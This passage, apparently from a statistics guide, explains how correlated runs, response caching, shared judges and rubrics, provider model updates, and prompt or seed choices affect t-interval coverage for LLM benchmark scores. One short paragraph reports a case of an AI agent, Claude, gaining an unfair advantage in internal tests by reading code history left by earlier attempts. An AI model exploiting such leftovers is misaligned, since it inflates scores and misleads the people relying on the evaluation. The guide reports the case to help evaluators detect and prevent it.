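Adding runs lowers coverage because it narrows the interval around μ + B rather than around the target, μ. It also hardly improves the estimate. With ρ = 0.2, the variance of the mean never falls below σ²/5, so a thousand runs that share one B estimate μ no better than five independent runs would.

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives about 67% as the coverage of a large-sample 95% interval when the true standard error is twice the calculated one. With three runs and ρ = 0.5, the ratio is also two, but coverage is 84% because the t multiplier for three runs is much larger.

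You can't detect any of this from the n scores. For a given B, they are independent normal draws with mean μ + B and variance σ²(1 − ρ), just like independent runs of a slightly better or worse system. Dropping the assumption of normality doesn't help. The sign test, for example, uses only the number of values above a proposed centre. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) shows that it rejects the true centre too often when all the values are equally correlated, and even when only two are correlated.

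Correlation may also fade with time, so that consecutive runs resemble each other more than distant ones do. If neighbouring runs have a correlation of 0.5 and it halves with each further step, the factor for five runs is about 1.8 instead of 2.45. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) adapts the t-test to such sequences in single-patient trials. Five scores are too few to estimate how fast the correlation fades, but longer gaps between runs would reduce the correlation.

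### Five runs on one afternoon

Whether runs are correlated depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose a system's mean score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one point, and runs on the same day vary around that day's mean, also with a standard deviation of one point. An evaluator does five runs in one afternoon.

The t interval has 95% coverage if the target is the mean score for that afternoon, because the runs are then independent. If the target is instead the average over days, all five runs share the same day's deviation, which accounts for half the variance of each score. ρ is therefore 0.5, and the same interval has 68% coverage.

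One run on each of five days would cost no more. The true standard error for the average over days would fall from 1.10 points to 0.63. The interval would typically extend 1.7 points on either side of the mean instead of 1.2, and would have 95% coverage.

Agricultural researchers face the same problem when they grow all their plants in one greenhouse. *From one environment to many* (2019) cites estimates of ρ for eight plant varieties infested with spider mites in four greenhouses. The estimates range from 0 to 0.30, with a median of 0.12. A 95% t interval from five observations in one greenhouse would have 90% coverage if ρ were 0.12 and 81% if it were 0.30.

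#### Do language models have good and bad days?

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 and averaged each set of ten. They conclude that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20% of the variance of these averages.

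A simpler calculation suggests that the time of day hardly mattered. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.26²/10 = 0.0068. The actual variance, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.0069. That puts ρ for answers given at the same time close to zero, and almost certainly below 0.02. The evidence for rhythms is also weak. Tschisgale and Wulff report six peaks, but the analysis compared nearly 90 frequencies with a 5% threshold, so four or five would exceed it by chance. All of these results come from one question put to one model.

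For *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on many models once a day. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and lower on 23 and 26 August. The researchers suggest that changes to deployed models may explain such swings, but ordinary run-to-run variation could also produce them. A second run each day would separate these two explanations, which a single daily run can't do. The 15 daily scores are still well suited to a t interval for the average over those two weeks.

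### How runs come to share a cause

#### Stored answers and reused seeds

Evaluation software often stores responses to save money. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, looks them up by the exact text of the prompt, so a second run with the same prompts can receive the first run's answers. If every answer comes from the store, the runs are copies and s is zero. Reuse is harder to notice when only some answers are stored. If all the runs reuse stored answers to questions that contribute a fifth of D, the variance in the number of right answers, then ρ is 0.2 and the interval from five runs has 86% coverage.

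The simplest way to prevent this is to turn off the response cache for repeat runs. If a provider may be caching responses without disclosing it, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests adding a meaningless unique string to each prompt. That study measured how often judge models, which mark other models' answers, change their verdicts on the same answers, but it did not add such strings itself. Every judge changed some verdicts, so no judge's responses were all cached, but partial caching could have made the judges look more consistent than they were. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna marked 82 pairs again with the response cache bypassed and gave the same verdict on 71, whereas cached responses would have matched on all 82.

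Prompt caching, which many providers offer, doesn't make runs dependent. It stores the model's internal calculations on a long prompt, but the model still draws a new answer each time.

Reusing a seed on a private server can also produce copies of the same run. *Your Team's Benchmarks Are Lying to Each Other* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that on a shared server, runs with the same seed usually differ somewhat. They therefore look like independent runs, though they may share much of their text. An evaluator should give each run a new seed and record it.

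#### Judges, rubrics and batches

If a judge model is too generous to long answers, it raises the scores of all five runs. This isn't a problem if the target is the score that this judge gives. If the target is the average score over a range of reasonable judges, the judge's bias is a shared component of the error, and more runs with the same judge can't reduce it. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines this problem by keeping the models' responses fixed and changing the judge. Other evaluators can do the same if they save their responses.

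Runs can also share marking criteria. In LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use software tools, however, a language model writes new criteria for each of the 95 tasks in every run, and a judge model applies them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of the same set-up, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent's behaviour, the criteria and the judge's verdicts were all generated anew in each run, so s includes the variation from all three. The t interval, 69.4% ± 2.3 points, is therefore reasonable for the mean score of the whole procedure.

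An evaluator who wrote the criteria once and used them for all five runs would get more consistent scores but a less reliable interval. If the criteria caused half the variance, s would typically fall to about 3.8 points, and the interval would contain the mean over possible sets of criteria 68% of the time. Nobody knows the real share, because the reruns changed everything at once. Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest measuring it by rescoring saved transcripts, first with fixed criteria and then with regenerated ones.

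Some evaluators save money by putting several items into one judge prompt. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that a verdict then depends on the other items in the prompt. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small judge approved more criteria when it assessed all the criteria for an answer at once than when it assessed each separately, and the size of the change depended on a criterion's position. If one prompt contains the answers from all five runs, the runs' scores affect each other directly. Separate calls prevent this. If they cost too much, each prompt should contain answers from only one run, with the items grouped and ordered at random for each run.

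#### The environment and earlier runs

Runs on the same computers share their limits on memory and time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Going from strict limits to no cap raised the score by six points and cut the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. A shared fixed limit makes runs dependent if the target is the average score over other people's set-ups, but not if the target is the score under that limit, because the limit is then part of the system under test. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose limits that don't affect the results in version 4.0.

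When an evaluation has a time limit, a run made during a slow hour can score lower. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues count any answer that takes more than five minutes as wrong, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit 8% of the time. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect formally. It recommends running evaluations at several times of day and on several days.

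Agents can also find what earlier runs left behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from previous attempts. Scores may then rise from one run to the next, so the runs are neither independent nor identically distributed. Starting every attempt from a clean copy of the environment prevents this. Evaluators can check for leftovers by plotting scores in run order and searching transcripts for files that a run read but didn't create.

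### Repeating whole sessions

An evaluator can't list every possible shared cause, but can repeat the entire procedure in several sessions, each on a different day with a fresh environment, new seeds and newly generated criteria. Each session's mean then counts as one observation, so the t interval's degrees of freedom are the number of sessions minus one.

Zhang and Fang (2018), in *On the lengths of t-based confidence intervals*, prove that this interval, computed from session means, is valid when runs are correlated within sessions but the sessions are independent. An interval that treats all the runs as independent has coverage below 95% however many sessions there are. By their formula, with five runs per session and a within-session correlation of ρ = 0.5, its coverage approaches 74% as the number of sessions grows. If the runs are independent, using session means loses some information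 and, for 25 runs in five sessions, makes the interval 28% wider on average.

Using session means from the start is safer than using them only if a test finds a shared component, because the test can miss one. The usual test multiplies the variance of the session means by the number of runs per session, then divides by the average variance within sessions. The result should be near 1 if the sessions don't differ. With two runs in each of five sessions, this test detects a correlation of 0.5 only 28% of the time.

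Tests can also miss some kinds of dependence. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems through providers' batch services, which process requests in an unknown order. Average pass rates for the five runs differed by at most 1.4 points, and runs with neighbouring labels agreed no more often than other pairs. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, neither check could detect a stored answer that the provider returned in all five runs. Stored answers would make a model look as if it never varied, and only Qwen-Turbo came close to that. They recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the runs.

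Interleaving, or alternating requests from different runs, works well for comparing two models because a slow hour affects both and partly cancels out of the difference. It is less suitable for estimating one system's average over days. If five runs alternate throughout one afternoon, they share all of that afternoon's disturbances, so s reflects almost none of them. The five interleaved passes in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave a standard deviation of 0.36 points for one judge's accuracy, but that figure doesn't include variation between days because all five took place on the same day. To estimate an average over days, an evaluator should finish each run before starting the next and leave time between runs. The questions should also be in a new random order each time, so that a slowdown at the same hour each day doesn't always affect the same ones.

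## What if the deployed model changes between runs?

Student's t interval assumes that every run score comes from the same distribution. Evaluators can keep a model unchanged if they run it on their own server, but if they use a provider's API, the provider may replace the model, move it to different chips or change its settings between runs. The effect on the interval depends on whether the change alters the average score or only the spread, and on whether it happens during the runs or after them.

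### A new average halfway through

Suppose three runs score 70, 71 and 69, the provider updates the model, and two more runs score 73.5 and 74.5. The t interval from all five is 71.6 ± 2.9. The old version averaged 70 and the new one 74, so 71.6 is probably not a good estimate of either version's score.

Let μ_j be the long-run mean of whichever system did run j, and let μ̄ be the average of the n values of μ_j. If the runs are independent and share the standard deviation σ, then

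average of s² = σ² + Σ(μ_j − μ̄)²/(n − 1)

The second term widens the interval, while the variance of x̄ around μ̄ is still σ²/n. With normal scores, the interval therefore contains μ̄ at least 95% of the time. But μ̄ depends on how many runs the evaluator finished before the update, and nobody uses an average of the two versions. More runs don't help, because with ten runs on each version and a σ of one point, the interval is typically 72 ± 1.1, which excludes both 70 and 74.

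An evaluator who knows when the update happened should analyse the versions separately. The last two runs give 74 ± 6.4. If the update changed the mean but not the spread, the evaluator can estimate σ from both batches. The squared distances from each batch's mean add up to 2 for the old version and 0.5 for the new one, with three degrees of freedom between them, so s = √(2.5/3) = 0.91. The interval for the new version is then 74 ± 3.182 × 0.91/√2, or 74 ± 2.1.

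Some services forward requests to several hosts. If the service picks a host at random for each question, the runs remain identically distributed and the interval is valid for the mean score of that mix of hosts. If it picks one host for each run, the scores may cluster around several values, and five runs can easily miss a rarely used host.

### A new spread around the same average

Changing the hardware can affect how many answers vary between runs without noticeably moving the average. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions. Repeating the same command changed whether the answer was marked correct on 1.3% of them, and switching to an older type of GPU changed this on 2.7%. Average accuracy moved by 0.02 and 0.14 points respectively, both within the range of chance.

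Unequal spreads do no harm to a 95% confidence interval if the scores are independent and normal with a common mean. Bakirov and Székely proved this, and Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic Based Correlation and Heterogeneity Robust Inference*, built a general method on it. The exact statement is that for any n ≥ 2 and any standard deviations σ_1 to σ_n, the two-sided t interval with error rate α contains μ with probability at least 1 − α, provided that

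α ≤ 2Φ(−√3) = 0.0833

The guarantee therefore holds for every interval with a confidence level of at least 91.7%. For a 90% interval, it holds only up to 14 runs, although with more runs the coverage never falls below about 89.9%. For an 80% interval, it holds only with two or three runs.

The main step in the proof shows that coverage is always lowest when k of the runs have equal standard deviations and the rest have none, so that they score exactly μ. If τ is the t-statistic of the k varying runs alone, the t-statistic of all n runs satisfies

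t² = k(n − 1)τ² / (n(k − 1) + (n − k)τ²)

For five runs, the interval misses μ when t² exceeds 2.776², or 7.71. If only one run varies, t² always equals 1. However large τ is, t² can't exceed 8/3 with two varying runs or 6 with three, so the interval never misses in any of these cases. With four varying runs, it misses when τ is more than 3.73 from zero, which happens 3.4% of the time, and with five it misses the usual 5% of the time. Unequal spreads can therefore only raise the interval's coverage.

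The theorem doesn't extend to prediction intervals, which also depend on the spread of the future runs. If the sixth score has twice the standard deviation of the first five, a 95% prediction interval contains the sixth score only 79% of the time.

### A change after the last run

A confidence interval still applies to the system that produced the runs, even if the provider later replaces that system. A prediction interval is about future runs, so the replacement can make it unreliable. Suppose an update moves the long-run mean by two run-to-run standard deviations. A 95% prediction interval for the next single score, computed from five earlier runs, then contains that score 71% of the time. The corresponding interval for the mean of the next five runs contains that mean 34% of the time.

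Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often deployed models change. They monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider's address, for over four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

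If changes happened at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be 1.6% during a week of runs and 19% in the three months afterwards. An evaluator who finishes quickly therefore has more reason to worry about changes after publication than during the experiment.

The rate of detected changes varied between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where 19 endpoints gave 6.9 endpoint-years of data. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. The method doesn't show whether benchmark scores changed, and one flagged change was probably only a superficial change to how the software labels tokens. The method may also have missed small changes because its threshold was strict.

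#### Faults and updates

Faults in the provider's servers can change benchmark scores even when the model name is fixed. InfoQ (2025) summarizes Anthropic's account of three such faults in August and September 2025. The first, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If those requests had succeeded 20 percentage points less often than usual, a run in that hour would have scored about three points lower. The second corrupted some outputs from Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September, and from two Opus models for part of that time. The third affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

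In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had found the causes, so an evaluator who checked in late August would not have seen the explanation. Such records are worth checking again some weeks after the runs.

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has also observed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day. Both can be true, since slow responses can cause time-outs even if the model is the same.

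In a well-known finding, the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes this drop as happening "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original researchers explicitly compared different versions. The finding therefore shows how much an update can change results, but it isn't evidence about whether a fixed version drifts.

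*GardenBench*'s trial run in July 2026 is also ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol's score peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and fell the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the deployed model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest the change may explain the fall, but a record high is usually followed by a lower score even if nothing changes. With about a hundred tests, sampling alone could give daily scores a standard deviation of up to about four points. In the main two-week run in August, no model showed a consistent trend.

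### The same model on different hosts

Blackwell and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's and OpenAI's APIs. They ran their 100 simple compass questions 90 times on each, at temperature 0 and with the same seed. The mean scores were 0.833 on Microsoft's API and 0.840 on OpenAI's, and a two-sample t-test gave t = 2.51 and p = 0.013.

The difference is less than one question in 100. These figures imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so with five runs per host, the standard error of the difference would have been 1.2 points, too large to detect it. Even with 90 runs per host, the test depends heavily on the runs being independent. Blackwell and colleagues ran the benchmark on Microsoft's API first and then on OpenAI's, so disturbances at either time could look like a difference between hosts. A correlation of only 0.02 between runs on the same host would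 reduce t from 2.51 to about 1.5. The two APIs also used different message formats, which may have affected the answers.

Larger differences are plausible for open-weight models, because hosts choose their own software and numerical precision. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the same open model and found combined quality scores from 73.8 to 78.6. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives the largest gap on a maths contest as 12.5 points in the abstract and 9.5 in the results.

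The effect of lower numerical precision also varies. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, storing both the Llama model's weights and the values they are multiplied by as 8-bit numbers caused no detectable loss of accuracy. Using 8-bit numbers for its attention calculations and the stored results they draw on lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and 4-bit weights lowered it by 1.7.

Hosts can also get the settings wrong. Moonshot, the developer of the open-weight Kimi models, traced a significant share of users' reports of odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, further tests found widespread differences between third-party hosts and the official API. The post gives no scores for those hosts, and Moonshot competes with them for customers.

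Two hosts of the same model can differ without either being faulty. *DiFR* (2025) compared the outputs of several hosts of a small Llama model with those of a reference copy and found substantial divergence, but notes that a different chat template, the text wrapped around a user's message, could cause it. API scores also may not carry over to consumer chat products. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested seven chat systems against the closest documented API models, because providers generally don't reveal exactly which version a chat product uses.

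### Changes to the machine or the benchmark

The computer that runs an agent's commands is part of the system being evaluated. Anthropic found that resource limits changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by six points. That is more than three times the largest run-to-run standard deviation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, although that study used a different benchmark. Moving to a larger machine after the third run may therefore change the mean considerably.

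The benchmark can change too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. They list changes in outside software among the ways such benchmarks deteriorate after release. Fixing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed their ranking.

Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which old results remain usable. If the first number changes, for example because tasks or resource limits changed, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work. If the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

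### Rerunning only what failed

Requests sometimes fail because of a server error or dropped connection, and evaluation software often retries them automatically. Retrying is harmless if the failure is unrelated to what the model would have answered. Time-outs can depend on the answer, because a model that writes long answers is more likely to run out of time. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit time limits.

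Let h_i be the probability that an attempt at question i times out, and p_i the probability that it gives a right answer within the limit. Counting time-outs as wrong gives an expected mark of p_i. Retrying once after each time-out raises it to p_i(1 + h_i). In *GardenBench*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and timed out 8% of the time. If the time-outs were spread evenly over the questions, one retry for each would raise its expected score to 64.8%. The higher score is the relevant one if users try again after a time-out rather than give up.

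Leaving failed requests out of the calculation similarly changes the target. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* checks whether hosts enforce the right settings. It excludes time-outs and server errors from its main rates but reports them separately, so that an unreliable host can't hide them.

Even a few missing questions can matter. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could range from 66.8% to 71.4%.

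Repeating a whole run because its score looks low biases the results. Suppose an evaluator repeats once any run that scores more than one standard deviation below the long-run mean, and keeps only the new score. With normal scores, this raises the expected mean by 0.24 standard deviations and reduces the standard deviation by 16%, so the interval is too high and too narrow. A retry days later may also reach a different version of the model. Evaluators should decide before the first run which faults justify a retry, apply the same rule to every model, and report how often they used it.

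### Records, plots and days

Blackwell and colleagues recommend recording the model, version, API, settings, number of repeats and date. For agents, the record should also include the host's name, the resource limits and the benchmark version. Some APIs can update a model automatically, so requesting a dated version is safer where one exists. Where the provider returns token probabilities, an evaluator can also send the same one-token request with every run to check whether the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks of this kind would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

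When comparing two models with alternating runs, the evaluator should apply the t formula to the differences within each pair. An update to only one model doesn't cancel out of those differences, so it also helps to plot each model's scores in time order. If the scores jump suddenly, the evaluator can check the provider's release notes for dates around the jump.

A formal trend test adds little when there are only five runs. It often misses real drift, so finding no trend is poor evidence that the system stayed the same. Five scores can fall in 120 orders, so if nothing is changing, the chance of a steady rise or fall is 2/120, or 1.7%. Swapping one pair of neighbours raises the two-sided p-value of a standard rank test to 8.3%, so only an unbroken rise or fall is significant at the 5% level. Testing the slope of a straight line fitted to normally distributed scores is not much better. If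 the long-run mean drifts steadily by two run-to-run standard deviations between the first run and the last, the slope test detects it about 20% of the time, and it detects a drift of four standard deviations only 57% of the time.

If the target is an average over days, each day's mean should count as one observation, like the session means described earlier. The days don't need equal numbers of runs. A mean of two runs varies more than a mean of six, but the theorem on unequal spreads covers that case if the daily means are independent and roughly normal around the same average.

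Ibragimov and Müller recommend the same approach when neighbouring observations are correlated. They divide the data into consecutive blocks and apply the t-test to one estimate per block. In a simulated regression with 128 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, a 5% test based on eight blocks had a false positive rate of 6.1%, compared with 19% to 30% for the standard corrections for correlation.

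## Can different prompts or random seeds count as runs?

Daily means can serve as the observations in a t interval because each day brings disturbances that the evaluator doesn't choose. Evaluators also report means and standard deviations over five prompt wordings or five random seeds. A t interval can be computed from any five numbers, but its 95% confidence level applies to the mean of a population from which they were drawn at random, and evaluators often don't draw their prompts or seeds from any population.

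### Fixed and random factors

A factor is anything that can differ between runs, such as the wording, the seed or the temperature. It is fixed if the evaluator cares about the particular values used and would reuse them in a repeat of the experiment. It is random if the values stand in for a larger population, so that a repeat would draw new ones. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* outlines five competing definitions of the two terms. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* connects the distinction to the target, which is a finite set of values if the factor is fixed and a larger population if it is random.

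In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompt wordings as random, like the questions, and treats the model and the temperature as fixed. Evaluators usually choose a model on purpose, and Messing compares the temperature to a dose.

Psycholinguists call this confusion the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a name from a 1973 paper by Clark. An experimenter tests many people on one list of nouns and one list of verbs, then draws a conclusion about all nouns and verbs. Another experimenter with different lists can find the opposite, and both results can be statistically significant. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, found the same problem with GPT-4. They asked it 500 times to count the mangoes in a list of 15 fruits. It was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and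 88.6% when it came after. That 27.4-point difference is much larger than the usual margin for 500 trials, which is about ±4 points.

### Whose wordings?

Five wordings from one evaluator probably reflect that person's habits, so they are likely to be more alike than wordings from five people. An evaluator who tries hard to make the wordings differ may instead exaggerate the spread.

*AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's writing is, compared a baseline prompt with five rewordings written by hand. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16, 7.40, 6.27, 7.67, 7.97 and 5.27 under the six wordings. The t formula gives 6.6 ± 1.3, but it is hard to say which other wordings this interval applies to, except perhaps ones that the same researchers would have written. Each average also came from only ten responses, so part of the spread between wordings may be due to variation between responses.

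One sound option is to treat the wordings as fixed, give the score for each, and report an interval for the mean over exactly those wordings. The other is to define a population of wordings and have a program sample from it. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *ReliableEval*. For multiple-choice tests, they vary the phrasing of the instruction and the order, labelling and separators of the answer options, and they sample uniformly from the variants that preserve meaning. Scores from such draws are independent and identically distributed, so a t interval can estimate the mean over this population. That mean may differ from the average score users would get, because users don't combine separators and labels at random.

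To choose the number of prompts, Lior and colleagues run a reference model on 100 sampled prompts and treat the mean score as the truth. They then look for the smallest subset size that meets their goal of a 90% chance that the subset's mean is within one percentage point of the truth. If prompt scores are normal with a standard deviation of 3 points, this takes (1.645 × 3)² = 24.4, or 25 prompts.

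Their recipe would give 26, but only because two departures from the goal nearly cancel. Using the 95th percentile of the error rather than the 90th would, on its own, raise the number to 35. Drawing the subsets from the same 100 prompts that define the truth lowers it again, because it makes the subset means look more accurate than they are.

Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The number of prompts needed varied with both the model and the benchmark. The number needed for a small Llama model was a safe upper limit for a larger one, so evaluators may be able to run the 100-prompt trial on a small model to save compute.

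### How much does wording matter?

If prompts count as runs, the interval depends largely on which prompts the population includes. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ten bare prompts gave a mean of 43.6% and a standard deviation of 14.4 points. Ten prompts that explained the task and listed the allowed answers gave 57.0% and 0.6 points. If each set were a random sample of its kind, the t intervals would be 43.6 ± 10.3 and 57.0 ± 0.4, which don't overlap. Instructions did not always help, and on a news-classification task they sometimes increased the spread.

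A single defective prompt can make prompts the largest source of variance in the mean. In Messing's own MMLU test, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the required answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance of the mean from 2.7% to 70%.

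*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still react to surface changes in prompts on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between the best and worst variant averaged 0.4 points among paraphrases and 6.5 points among word-level changes such as typos. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gaps were 5.7 and 9.3 points. These figures include ordinary run-to-run variation, because each prompt had only one run. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues suggest may have standardized the language and made the questions easier.

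#### The shape of prompt scores

We have less reason to expect a normal distribution for scores from different prompts than for scores from repeated runs. Variation between runs combines the effects of chance on many separate questions, while a badly worded prompt can affect every question at once.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried twelve prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25, roughly what guessing would achieve, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Twelve evenly spaced scores over that range would have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the largest possible value is 0.34, so the scores must have bunched towards the two ends. A t interval from five of these templates could easily miss one of the groups, as with the agent whose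 tool sometimes failed.

Most of this spread came from the scoring. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for these judged scores, which conflicts with that standard deviation because twelve scores with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.036. A range of 0.017 would fit. Because scoring can create this kind of spread, an evaluator should read some of the answers marked wrong before treating prompt variation as a property of the model.

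### Four prompts, five runs each

Now take four wordings drawn at random from a stated population, with five runs on each. Write run k on wording j as

x_jk = μ + A_j + e_jk

where μ is the mean score over the population of wordings, A_j is the effect of wording j, and e_jk is the variation of a single run. All the A_j and e_jk are independent and normal. The A_j have a standard deviation of 3 points and the e_jk of 1 point.

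These sizes are plausible for agents. Messing counts each agent scaffold as a different prompt and estimates that a given model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 varied between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This excludes any effect that a scaffold had on all models.

The mean of five runs on one wording has variance 9 + 1/5 = 9.2. The grand mean x̄ averages four of these means, so its variance is 9.2/4 = 2.3 and its true standard error is 1.52 points.

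An evaluator who treats the 20 scores as independent gets a much smaller figure. On average, the squared distances from the grand mean add up as follows:

- Between wordings: 5 × 3 × 9.2 = 138
- Within wordings: 4 × 4 × 1 = 16

The total is 154. Dividing by 19 gives 8.11, so s is about 2.85. The apparent standard error is 2.85/√20 = 0.64. With a critical value of 2.093 for 19 degrees of freedom, the interval is x̄ ± 1.3, which contains μ only 57% of the time.

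The correct calculation uses only the four prompt means. Their standard deviation is typically √9.2 = 3.03, so the standard error is 3.03/√4 = 1.52. With three degrees of freedom, the critical value is 3.182, so the interval is x̄ ± 4.8.

If the evaluator cares only about these four wordings, A_1 to A_4 are fixed and contribute no error. The pooled standard deviation within wordings is about 1, with 16 degrees of freedom, so the interval is x̄ ± 2.120 × 1/√20, or ±0.5. The naive ±1.3 is far too narrow for the population and more than twice as wide as necessary for the four wordings.

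#### Why extra runs barely help

With r runs on each of four wordings, the variance of the grand mean is

(9 + 1/r)/4

Extra runs shrink only the 1/r. The variance is 2.50 with one run per wording, 2.30 with five, and never falls below 2.25. Extra wordings reduce both terms and also add degrees of freedom:

| Wordings | Runs on each | Total runs | Typical half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5.0 |
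| 4 | 5 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.5 |

An evaluator who can do 20 runs should therefore use 20 wordings once each, if the population has that many. The resulting interval is about as narrow as the naive one and has 95% coverage.

Runs on the same wording have a correlation of 0.9. With five runs per wording, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ from the formula for correlated runs is 4.6, so the 20 runs give as much information as about 20/4.6 = 4.3 independent runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same factor, known as the design effect, to test prompts generated from shared templates.

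Four wordings also give a poor estimate of how much wordings vary. Gelman, in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, notes that a population variance is difficult to estimate from five levels. If four prompt means have a standard deviation of 3.03, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 11.3. The t multiplier of 3.182 allows for this uncertainty. Messing's formula uses 1.96 regardless of the number of prompts, so with four prompts and little variation from other sources, its coverage would be about 86%.

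Running each prompt several times helps more when results vary more between runs of the same prompt than between prompts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas, and repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. With four prompts, going from one response per prompt to five would narrow the interval by about 9% for originality and 46% for the number of ideas.

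A bootstrap should follow the same structure. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes a test with 100 prompts and 100 outputs for each. Its bootstrap resamples prompts and keeps each prompt's outputs together, so it doesn't treat the 10,000 outputs as independent observations.

### What does the seed control?

#### Decoding seeds

Runs that differ only in the decoding seed, which controls the random sampling of tokens, are ordinary repeats. They count towards n if the goal is to estimate the long-run mean score of one model with one prompt.

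Fixing the seed is useful for finding software bugs, but it removes the variation that the interval is supposed to measure. If σ is 2 points, a run with seed 42 is typically about 2 points from the long-run mean, just like a run with any other seed.

#### Example seeds

Many benchmarks use few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before each question. A random seed selects these examples from a pool or sets their order. The pool is the population, and the software already samples from it. If each run uses a new draw, the t interval estimates the mean score over possible selections from that pool.

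If all five runs use the same examples in the prompt, those examples affect every score in the same way, and the interval applies only to them. An evaluator should also check what else the seed changes. For example, on the factual benchmark SimpleQA, Lior and colleagues drew new examples, new instructions and a new set of 1,000 questions for each run, so the spread of their scores includes variation from all three.

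#### Training seeds

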